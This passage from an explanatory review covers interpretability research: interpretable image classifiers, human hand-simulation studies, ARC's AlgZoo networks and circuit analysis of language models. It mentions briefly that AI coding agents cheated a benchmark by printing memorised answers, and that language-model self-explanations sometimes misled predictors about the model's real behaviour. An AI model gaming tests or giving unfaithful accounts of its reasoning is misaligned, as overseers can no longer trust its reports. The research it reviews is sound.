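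Other results show a loss. In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), an improved concept model trailed an opaque method, a linear classifier on the features of a pretrained network, by 3.45% on average. *Transparent AI* (2025) suggests that gaps may be larger for data with many inputs and subtle patterns, a description that fits images. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which didn't use images, the opaque model also did better, with a 91.7% chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, compared with 90.0% for an additive model.

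Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as interpretable. If a readable last step is enough, Rudin's claim holds on some image tasks and fails by a few points on others. None of the designs makes the whole route from pixel to label readable, so these results don't support the claim if interpretability requires that. BagNets are the only one of the three designs to restrict which pixels can interact, and they lose the most accuracy. This is consistent with the idea that accurate networks are hard to trace because of interactions between pixels, though three designs tested on different tasks can't establish it.

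Accuracy is also much easier to measure than interpretability, and a model can score well even when its explanations are meaningless. In the 2025 study of concept models, the models still classified images well with 512 random words in place of the concepts.

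## Studies of people tracing models by hand

People who work through a small decision tree by hand can usually reach the right output and say what happens when one input changes. They make more mistakes with a linear model. With even a tiny neural network, their answers about a changed input are hardly better than guesses. Most of this evidence comes from models with two to eight inputs, far fewer than the 784 pixels of a small image.

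### Three small models on paper

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 people two tasks with each of three models: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. In the simulation task, participants ran the model by hand on a given input and answered yes or no. In the "what if" task, they were given a new value for one input and had to give the new output.

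Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results. For the network, they filled in the same kind of worksheet for every unit, with one page per layer. For the "what if" question, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks to redo them. They spent much less time on this question, which suggests they reasoned about the change instead of starting again.

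The models had two, three or five inputs with names like "a" and "b", and Slack and colleagues used artificial data so that nobody could use outside knowledge. They chose the inputs so that half the right answers were "yes" and the change altered the output half the time. Guessing therefore gives 50% on either task, as does assuming that the change makes no difference. Independent guesses would get both tasks right 25% of the time. The results cover the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best.

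| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

After correcting for multiple comparisons, Slack and colleagues could not distinguish the network's 54% from guessing. Of the 556 participants who had run the network correctly, 337 (61%) also got the changed input right. The corresponding figures are 83% for the tree and 72% for the logistic regression.

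For logistic regression, 38% of participants gave the wrong answer for the changed input. This is surprising, because working out the effect of a change in a linear model takes only one multiplication. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants never understood the worksheets.

The network takes more work to trace. Slack and colleagues describe it as having one hidden layer of three units, but the worksheet they reproduce has two such layers. With two inputs, that makes 18 multiplications, compared with two for the logistic regression. In their example, a is −85, b is −17 and the output is "no". The question is what happens if a becomes −89. Two of the first-layer units rise, from 206.54 to 216.22 and from 16.42 to 17.26, while the third stays at zero. Neither rising unit has a positive weight into the second layer, so all three units there stay at zero and the output is still "no".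 Someone who thinks to check the signs of the weights can see this without calculating anything, but the worksheet includes no hint to do so.

### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also tested a measure of difficulty that works for any kind of model: the number of arithmetic and true-or-false operations a computer performs to run the model on one input. At each branching point of a tree, the computer looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and makes a comparison, which counts as three operations. It performs two more at the leaf. In their example tree, the input a = −80, b = 200 passes five branching points and takes 17 operations, while a = −64, b = 115 passes ten and takes 32. The count therefore measures how hard it is to follow a particular input, in line with Lipton's distinction between path length and the size of the whole tree.

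Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, whichever model they were using. Accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The logistic regressions and networks covered a narrower range of operation counts, and the two ranges did not overlap, so it is hard to separate the effect of more operations from the effect of model type.

Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. But Slack and colleagues included no tree or logistic regression of that size, because it might have been too big to display. We therefore can't tell whether people failed because the calculation was long or because the model was a neural network. Some of the tree's advantage may also come from its flow chart layout. The logistic regression and the network shared a worksheet format, and the difference between them on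 the original input was not statistically significant.

### Rules, concepts and extra time

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the complexity of one type of model, decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. The rules described the meals and medicines that suited imaginary aliens. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions.

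People took about one second longer to answer correctly for each extra rule, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each extra concept, meaning a combination of conditions that several rules used, added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled out its conditions. Concept bottleneck models also use named concepts, but the slowdown may be smaller for them because most people are already familiar with concepts like "black wings".

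None of these variations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, which they think made difficulty show up as extra time. Their practice questions also filtered participants more strictly than Slack and colleagues' addition check, which may help explain why only Slack and colleagues saw accuracy fall.

The type of question affected accuracy more. In one task, Lage and colleagues changed a single fact about the alien and asked whether this would make a suitable recommendation unsuitable, or the reverse. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer than on simulation, and their odds of answering correctly were 31% to 82% lower. Slack and colleagues found no such drop for trees, probably because their participants had already worked out the original output, whereas Lage and colleagues' participants had to apply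 the rules to both versions.

### Finding a change that flips the answer

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, also asked people to search for a change themselves. Their 340 participants worked with small neural networks that classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Each participant's explanation was a simpler model that agreed with the network on 90% of the examples. It was either a decision tree, a list of weights or a mixture of the two. In some trials the explanation was hidden, so people had to rely on memory.

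| Task | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the network's answer for mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the network's answer for wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change one attribute of a wine to flip the answer | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy in the first two rows. The tree helped people more than the weights did while they could see it, but they seemed to remember the weights better. Hiding the tree lowered accuracy on mushrooms from 78.7% to 63.9%, while hiding the weights made no significant difference.

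Participants found it harder to find a change that flipped the answer than to predict the answer. For wine, they did better with weights than with a tree. Those with a tree made smaller changes, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute to participants trying to recall exact thresholds. For mushrooms, the type of explanation made no significant difference. Some failures were not the participants' fault, because a change that flips the simpler model may not flip the network. Even so, the best format for predicting an answer may not be the best for finding a change that flips it.

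Making the explanations more complex had no significant effect, but the range was small. The trees had a depth of two or three, and the lists had three or six weights.

In studies of image classifiers, people have read explanations instead of tracing pixels. In *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, participants saw which parts of an image a network had matched to its learned examples, and then predicted the network's decision. They were right 96% of the time for a design called ProtoPNet but only 49% for ProtoPool, in which one learned example can belong to several classes. Both designs are meant to be interpretable, so building a model for that purpose doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. Participants did not have to predict the effect of changing the image.

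### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

People who can predict a model's output don't necessarily notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, 998 people saw a model with either two or eight inputs, and either saw its weights or saw only its predictions. Another 252 had no model. The two-input model was

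price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

People who saw this formula predicted the model's output most accurately, while those who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. Seeing the short formula didn't lead people to follow the model more closely on typical apartments, although they would have been more accurate if they had adopted its predictions.

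The test also included an invented apartment of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula gives a price of $1,516,000, which is far too high because the formula ignores how few bedrooms there are. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices ten times lower, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, tested whether the weights had distracted participants from the apartment itself. When a message pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms, people who saw the weights did about as well as everyone else at correcting the price. Without the message, they again did worse. This is good evidence for distraction, though all four experiments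 used the same task and similar models.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used the formula to design the apartment, since they could see from the $350,000 weight on bathrooms that extra ones would inflate the predicted price. A visible formula can therefore help someone looking for faults, even if it distracts someone pricing apartments. The researchers suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, and warning users about unusual cases.

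### AI systems as predictors

Some recent experiments replace the human participants with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a printed description of a trained model and asked it for the output for a given input, the effect of changing an input, or the input value that would produce a given output. The trained models predicted numbers instead of labels.

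On 157 questions, GPT-4o scored 69% for ordinary linear regression, 66% for a small tree, 49% for an additive model of the kind Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, and 17% for TabPFN, an opaque neural network. The additive model's printout gets longer with more data. GPT-4o is an old model, so the differences between its scores are more informative than the scores themselves. The ranking was similar when Singh and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.4.

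The researchers then had AI coding agents design new models that would be both accurate and easy for a language model to read. One of them, HingeEBM, predicted nearly as well as TabPFN and scored 71%. However, its printout simplifies its actual calculation, so even a reader who follows the printout perfectly traces only an approximation. In some other designs, the agents cheated by making the model print the answers to questions they had seen during development.

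In other experiments, the system to predict is a language model, and the explanation is its own written account of its answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 language models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two features. Reading the explanation raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, removing 11% to 37% of their errors.

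But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that explanations also helped people predict a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. A weaker AI predictor gained about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one about 15, partly because the stronger one already did better without the explanation.

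The benefit doesn't extend to every task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that ordinary explanations did not help any of five AI predictors with unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained specific claims that were often false. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) notes that an explanation can rarely identify a single free-text output, because so many are possible. A classifier has a short list of labels, so Mayne and colleagues' result is more relevant here. It shows only that an explanation can help with prediction, not that anyone has traced the calculation.

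### Whether hand simulation is the right test

A computer can run any of these small models on a changed input in a fraction of a second and without mistakes, so it isn't obvious why people should have to do it by hand.

Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer may want to check the calculation and argue about how the score would change if a fact about the client were different. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention field workers who apply decision rules themselves. Slack and colleagues treat calculating a model's output and working out how it would change as a minimum requirement for interpretability. A model should not be called interpretable if people fail these tasks, but passing them proves little more than that the model meets this minimum. Prediction tasks also have right answers, which makes them more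 reliable than asking people how they feel about a model. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one, but followed both equally closely.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev would have a computer explain even decision trees and decision lists, because people who read them can easily miss which conditions matter. Hand simulation can also be a poor measure of understanding. A person can complete Slack and colleagues' worksheet by following the instructions without knowing what the model does, and someone who understands the model well can fail because of one wrong multiplication.

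These objections are convincing when the task is only to calculate an output, since we learn little from watching a person do the 7,840 multiplications of a linear digit classifier. They are weaker when people have to predict the effect of a change before running the model. A computer can calculate the effect of any change we specify, but someone still has to choose which changes to try and notice when a result makes no sense. A person who can predict the effects of most changes is better placed to do both. The best test would therefore let people use a calculator, ask them to predict the effect of a change, and then run the model to check.

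AI predictors make such tests much cheaper, but they can't yet replace human participants. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well the predictors' scores reflect what people can understand. A language model might correctly trace a change through a printout that no person would have the patience to read.

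## Tracing every step of very small networks

Researchers have fully explained why a trained network with 10 parameters gets its answers right, and have more or less explained one with 32. Nobody has done this for a similar network with 432 parameters, although a person with a calculator could trace any single input through it. Researchers have also explained parts of larger networks by less demanding standards, but under those standards several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

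### Regions where a network is linear

A ReLU unit is on if its weighted input is positive, and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so it behaves exactly like a linear classifier. When a pixel change switches a unit on or off, the weights of that linear classifier may change.

The network 1 − relu(1 − x1 − x2), which computes min(1, x1 + x2), has one hidden unit and two regions, with a border where the pixels add up to 1. The gradient at (0.6, 0.6) did not reflect the drop of 0.4 from switching x1 off because it describes only the region where the input starts. As x1 darkens, the output stays at 1 until x1 reaches 0.4, where the input crosses the border. After that, the output falls as fast as x1 does.

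*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) defines an activation region as the set of inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off units. Every region is convex, so a straight line can't leave a region and come back to it. Changing one pixel steadily from black to white moves the image along a straight line. A computer can therefore trace the change exactly by finding where the line crosses each border and adding up the linear effects between crossings.

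### How the number of regions grows

In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each unit's border is a straight line across the plane of possible inputs. Three lines in general position cut the plane into seven pieces. For m units and n inputs, the number of regions is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. With two inputs, 10 units give 56 regions and 100 units give 5,051. If there are at least as many inputs as units, every on-off pattern occurs, so 100 units that read a 784-pixel image give 2^100 regions, or about 10^30.

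Depth can increase the number of straight pieces much faster, because a layer can map several parts of its input to the same values, which later layers then process identically. For example, 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying the function again to the result gives two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers of two units can therefore produce 1,024 pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 units can produce at most 21.

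Trained networks seem to have far fewer regions than this maximum. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices of image space. A network with N units started with about N²/2 regions per slice, whatever its depth. During training the count dipped slightly and recovered, but never grew exponentially. For three layers of 20 units, N²/2 is 1,800, compared with 2^60 (about 10^18) possible patterns. They also proved that the average number of regions has an upper limit that doesn't depend on depth, provided the network's gradients and constants stay within certain bounds.

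These low counts make a single pixel change easier to trace, since the same rule applied to a straight line gives only about N regions, or 60 for this network. Listing the regions of the whole image space would be impossible. When a network has fewer units than pixels, Hanin and Rolnick's limit is 2^N, the number of possible patterns.

### Networks that find the second-largest number

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to explain the behaviour of neural networks, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of classifiers that read a list of numbers and return the position of the second-largest.

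These networks read one number at a time and store what they need in a list of hidden units, h, which starts at zero. For each new number x, the network computes

new h = relu(W·h + u·x)

After the last number, the network computes the scores for the positions as V·h. Its only parameters are the weights W, u and V, and it uses the same W and u at every step. ARC measures accuracy on numbers drawn at random from a standard normal distribution.

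| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Hidden units | Accuracy | State of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 4 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood |
| 432 | 10 | 16 | 95.3% | Partly understood |

### The 10-parameter network, region by region

With only two numbers, x0 and x1, the second-largest is the smaller one. Let D be the score for the position of x1 minus the score for the position of x0. The network is right if D is positive when x0 is larger and negative when x1 is larger.

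We can simplify the equations by rescaling each hidden unit, which changes its weights but not the network's output. The weights on the incoming number then become +1 for one unit and −1 for the other. After the first number, the units hold relu(x0) and relu(−x0). After the second, they hold

a = relu(x1 − p·relu(x0) + q·relu(−x0))

b = relu(−x1 + r·relu(x0) − s·relu(−x0))

and D = B·b − A·a. In the trained network, A and B are positive, p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1.

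If x0 is positive, these become a = relu(x1 − p·x0) and b = relu(r·x0 − x1), which gives three regions:

- If x1 is below p·x0, only b is on. D is positive, which is right because x1 is smaller than x0.
- If x1 is above r·x0, only a is on. D is negative, which is right because x1 is larger than x0.
- If x1 is between p·x0 and r·x0, both are on, and D = (A·p + B·r)·x0 − (A + B)·x1.

A negative x0 gives three more regions of the same kind. The network can therefore make mistakes only in the two regions where both units are on. It would make none there if the coefficients of x0 and x1 were equal, and training has made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

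This tiny mismatch tilts the line where D = 0 away from the line where x0 = x1, by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions. The network is wrong only for inputs in the two thin wedges between these lines. Random inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full circle is 2π radians, so

error rate ≈ (2 × 1/4,096) / 2π = 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured by running the network. The analysis also shows that the error disappears when p, q, r and s are all 1 and A equals B, because D is then proportional to x0 − x1 everywhere.

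### ARC's standard of understanding

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers an explanation of a network's accuracy good if it lets you deduce an estimate of that accuracy from the weights. People usually estimate accuracy by running the network on random inputs and counting the mistakes, which assumes that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) rules out that assumption for the network and for any part of it. The deduced estimate must also be at least as accurate as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. For the 10-parameter network, a handful of operations gave an estimate that would have taken tens of thousands of samples to match.

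"Full understanding" requires more, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tests for it with surprise accounting. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates the method with a worked example. Each fact about the weights that the explanation has to check, and that could have been otherwise, adds to a total measured in bits. A check with two equally likely results adds 1 bit. For the 10-parameter network, the signs and sizes of the weights add 14 bits, comparing coefficients in the four safe regions adds 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each, for a total of 40 bits. ARC compares this total with the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network, and considers it plausible that the two match.

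Listing the regions would fail this test for a much deeper network, because the number of regions would grow exponentially with depth and checking them all would take far more bits than the weights contain.

Most other standards in use are weaker. One requires only a part of the network that gives the same outputs on a set of test inputs, and another requires a formula that fits the values of some hidden units. An explanation can meet either standard without showing why the network is right 95% of the time rather than 60%.

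ARC's standard is demanding, but it doesn't measure whether people can follow the explanation. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'". The standard is also hard to apply to image classifiers, because deducing a classifier's accuracy requires a mathematical description of its inputs, and handwritten digits don't have one as a bell curve does. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC has spent very little time on concrete problems with real data.

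### Where the analysis of the larger networks stops

For the 32-parameter network, listing every region was already too laborious to count as a good explanation. ARC's researchers instead used approximate symmetries among the weights to handle many regions together. Their estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling, but the researchers are less certain that they fully understand the network. They used what they learned to build an improved version by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

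In the 432-parameter network, they looked for hidden units with a recognisable job. Units 2 and 4 hardly depend on the other units, and approximately follow these rules when a new number x arrives:

new unit 2 = relu(unit 2 + unit 4)

new unit 4 = relu(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

If the numbers are 3, 5 and 2, the two units go from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). Their sum is always the largest number so far, or 0 if all the numbers have been negative.

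Three other units build on this pair. Unit 7 computes how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far. Unit 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest, and unit 1 leaves out the one before that. Such units are useful because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC's researchers extended this idea in a hand-built network with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy.

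They could not get much further with the trained network, for three reasons. Most of the remaining 11 units have many strong connections, so they are hard to separate. Most of the trained units have no known counterpart in the hand-built network. And the rules for the five units are approximate, with errors that matter more for the more complex units. ARC therefore has no deduced estimate of this network's accuracy that is competitive with sampling, and has publicly challenged others to find one.

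Predicting the effect of a given change is still easy. Each of the ten steps takes at most 272 multiplications and the scores take 160, for a total of at most 2,880. This is less than half the number a linear classifier needs for a 784-pixel digit. Finding a shorter account that covers all inputs is difficult.

### Attempts since January 2026

Two readers made progress after ARC posted *AlgZoo* on an online forum. One found that a simple formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in units 1, 6, 7 and 8. The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. This reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce that behaviour, and hadn't studied most of the other units.

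Martin Keane found that disabling almost any unit badly reduced accuracy. Setting every number except the two largest to zero raised accuracy to 100%, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause the mistakes by interfering. Keane also noticed that the set of active units becomes fairly stable after a large input. Once that set is known, each step is linear, so all the later steps combine into a single linear calculation. This calculation depends on which positions hold the largest and second-largest numbers, and ten positions allow 90 such arrangements. Another commenter asked Keane to turn an earlier version of the argument into an estimate of accuracy by deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane described the linear calculations in reply but gave no estimate.

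ARC has since beaten sampling on much larger networks, but only ones with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Alignment Research Center, May 2026) describes a way to estimate a network's average output without running it, by tracking approximately how the distribution of values changes from one layer to the next. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, but it often took longer because ARC had not optimised the program.

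Training gives weights a structure that this method doesn't track. The paper behind the result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that deduction can always match other ways of estimating if it also has the history of how training produced the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding and using learned structure. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives a less than 50% chance that good explanations of networks are practical to find. The 432-parameter challenge therefore appears to remain open.

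### Many explanations for one network

Even when researchers can examine every part of a network, they may not arrive at one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks to compute logic functions such as "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. There are several ways to compute it from simpler steps, including:

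- (x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)
- (x1 and not x2) or (x2 and not x1)

One of their networks had two hidden layers of three units. They tested every circuit in it by removing everything else, and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each unit in a circuit with a logical step, such as "and" or "or", consistent with its values. The circuits had an average of 536 valid labellings each, or more than 45,000 in total.

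They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate formulas and looking for groups of units that matched each formula's intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if intervening on the units always had the same effect as intervening on the corresponding steps. They found perfect matches for both formulas, 159 in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

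Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in an image classifier that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. The classifier has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and three of 3 units. They could search only the small layers at the end, but found 3,209 circuits there that worked perfectly. Exhaustive searches can't handle much larger networks, because the number of possible circuits grows too fast with network size.

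Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that any of the explanations will do for someone who only wants to predict a network's outputs, since they all match those outputs. But someone who wants to know which route a change took has to choose between them, and picking the simplest circuit did not settle the choice in these experiments. Part of the problem is that a circuit can pass the tests by working on its own, even if the complete network gets its answer partly through other units. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and any omission must be justified.

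### Digit classifiers built from products

Some designers avoid the borders between regions by replacing ReLU units with bilinear ones, which multiply two weighted sums of the inputs. With one such layer and no added constants, the score for each digit is a sum over pairs of pixels:

score = sum over all i and j of Qij · xi · xj

The table Q, which comes directly from the network's weights, can be arranged so that Qij = Qji. If pixel i changes by d, the score changes by exactly

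2d · (Qi1·x1 + Qi2·x2 + … + Qin·xn) + d² · Qii

where the x values are those before the change. This formula holds for every image, but the effect of the change depends on all the pixels that share a nonzero entry with pixel i. For a 784-pixel image, Q has 307,720 different entries per digit, too many to read.

A standard calculation makes the table easier to read by rewriting the score as a weighted sum of squares:

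score = λ1 · (e1 · x)² + λ2 · (e2 · x)² + …

Each e is an eigenvector, a pattern with one value per pixel, and its eigenvalue λ is the pattern's weight. For example, the product x1·x2 equals (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4, so the first pattern adds the two pixels and the second subtracts x2 from x1.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the most important patterns for MNIST digits looked like whole digits or parts of their curves. When nothing was done to prevent overfitting, some patterns focused on a few stray pixels, but adding random noise to the training images made them more like digits. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) found that a network still performs well after patterns with small eigenvalues are removed. The reduced network is much easier to read, but it no longer gives the exact effect of an input change on the original network.

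These classifiers come closer than most to showing every step from pixel to score. The method's main limitation is that it works only for bilinear networks. Adding a second bilinear layer makes the score depend on products of four pixels, so tracing quickly gets more complicated.

### Networks with most weights set to zero

Removing most of a network's connections during training also makes it easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is not zero.

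They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers each, so the model acts as a two-label classifier on every task. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything outside it at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models of similar overall ability. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

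One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (such as individual units) and 9 connections. In an early layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, which copies information from one position in the text to another, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value. Changing the opening mark from double to single therefore makes the copied value negative, and the model closes the quotation with a single mark.

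Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that a longer list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to known examples, because they used the explanation to predict a failure they had not yet seen.

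However, they explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Each explanation covers one task, not the whole model. For the quotation mark task, the circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between the four main components and the rest of the network.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked for explanations of single weights instead of whole tasks. It found them for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. However, a weight can have a different role in each circuit that uses it.

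Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Among sparse models with the same number of nonzero weights, larger ones are more capable and easier to interpret. But Gao and colleagues have not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They have early results from training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate between the two, so that researchers could study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one.

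## Tracing selected behaviour in large networks

Researchers can't yet explain a large language model as fully as the Alignment Research Center explained its 10-parameter network. Instead, they choose one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for the parts of the model that produce it. Their tools work on models with tens of billions of parameters, and experiments often confirm the main steps the tools find. But the explanations are partial, and different examples of the same behaviour can lead to different explanations.

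### Choosing a word as classification

A language model takes a text as input and computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in a fixed vocabulary. A program turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to choose the next token. If the program always chooses the token with the highest score, the model is a classifier with one label for each token in the vocabulary. Replacing a word in the text is like changing a pixel in an image, and one forward pass gives all the new scores.

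Researchers usually compare only a few labels. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues give models the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and subtract the score for "John" from the score for "Mary". The result is a margin between two labels, like the one between "3" and "8".

Current language models are transformers. Besides attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, they have MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron), which consist of ordinary units and process each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components read. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, use the fact that each final score is a sum of contributions, divided by a scaling factor:

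score for a token = (contribution of component 1 + contribution of component 2 + …) / scaling factor

For a given text, we can read this sum as we would a linear classifier's. But we can't use it to predict the effect of a new word, because changing the text can change every contribution, just as changing a pixel changes the weights in a B-cos network.

### Activation patching

Activation patching shows which components carry the effect of a change in the text, such as a change to the sentence about John and Mary.

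1. Run the model on the original text and record the margin.
2. Change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". Run the model on this text and save the output of every component.
3. Run the model on the original text again, but overwrite one component's output with its saved value. Let all later components recompute their outputs.
4. Compare the new margin with the one from step 1.

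If the margin moves a long way towards its value for the altered text, the component carried information about the change.

Suppose component A outputs 1 for the original text and −1 for the altered one, component C copies A, and the margin is A + 2C. The margin is 3 for the original text and −3 for the altered one. If we overwrite A with −1, C also becomes −1 and the margin falls to −3, so A's total effect is −6. We can also patch a single connection by sending −1 from A to the final sum while C still receives 1. The margin is then −1 + 2 = 1, so A's direct effect is −2 and the other −4 passes through C.

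Patching is less artificial than setting an output to zero because it uses values that the component really produces. But it still combines values from two texts, and that combination may never occur in ordinary use. Masked photographs may also never occur in ordinary use.

Tigges and colleagues define a circuit as the smallest part of a model that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. To test faithfulness, they leave the circuit unchanged and patch everything outside it with values from the altered text. The circuit passes if the model's output still favours "Mary".

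Finding the circuit takes much more work than testing it. *MechRL* (2026) counts 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers and roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Finding a smallest circuit is NP-hard, and even patching the connections one by one is slow. Tigges and colleagues therefore use gradients to estimate the importance of all the connections at once. They look for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that achieves at least 80% of the model's performance. This set often contains less than 5% of the model's connections.

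For the John and Mary task, the circuit has three steps. One group of heads detects that "John" has appeared twice. A second group uses this information to direct a third group away from "John", and the third group copies "Mary" to the end of the text.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Heads and layers are large components that often do several unrelated jobs. Studying single units instead helps little, because one unit may respond to several unrelated concepts. A likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) address this by building a more readable substitute for part of the model. They did this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

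The substitute replaces the MLP layers with units called features. Each feature reads the running total at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The features are trained to reproduce the original layers' outputs, with a penalty on activity so that only a few are active at a time. The largest substitute for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

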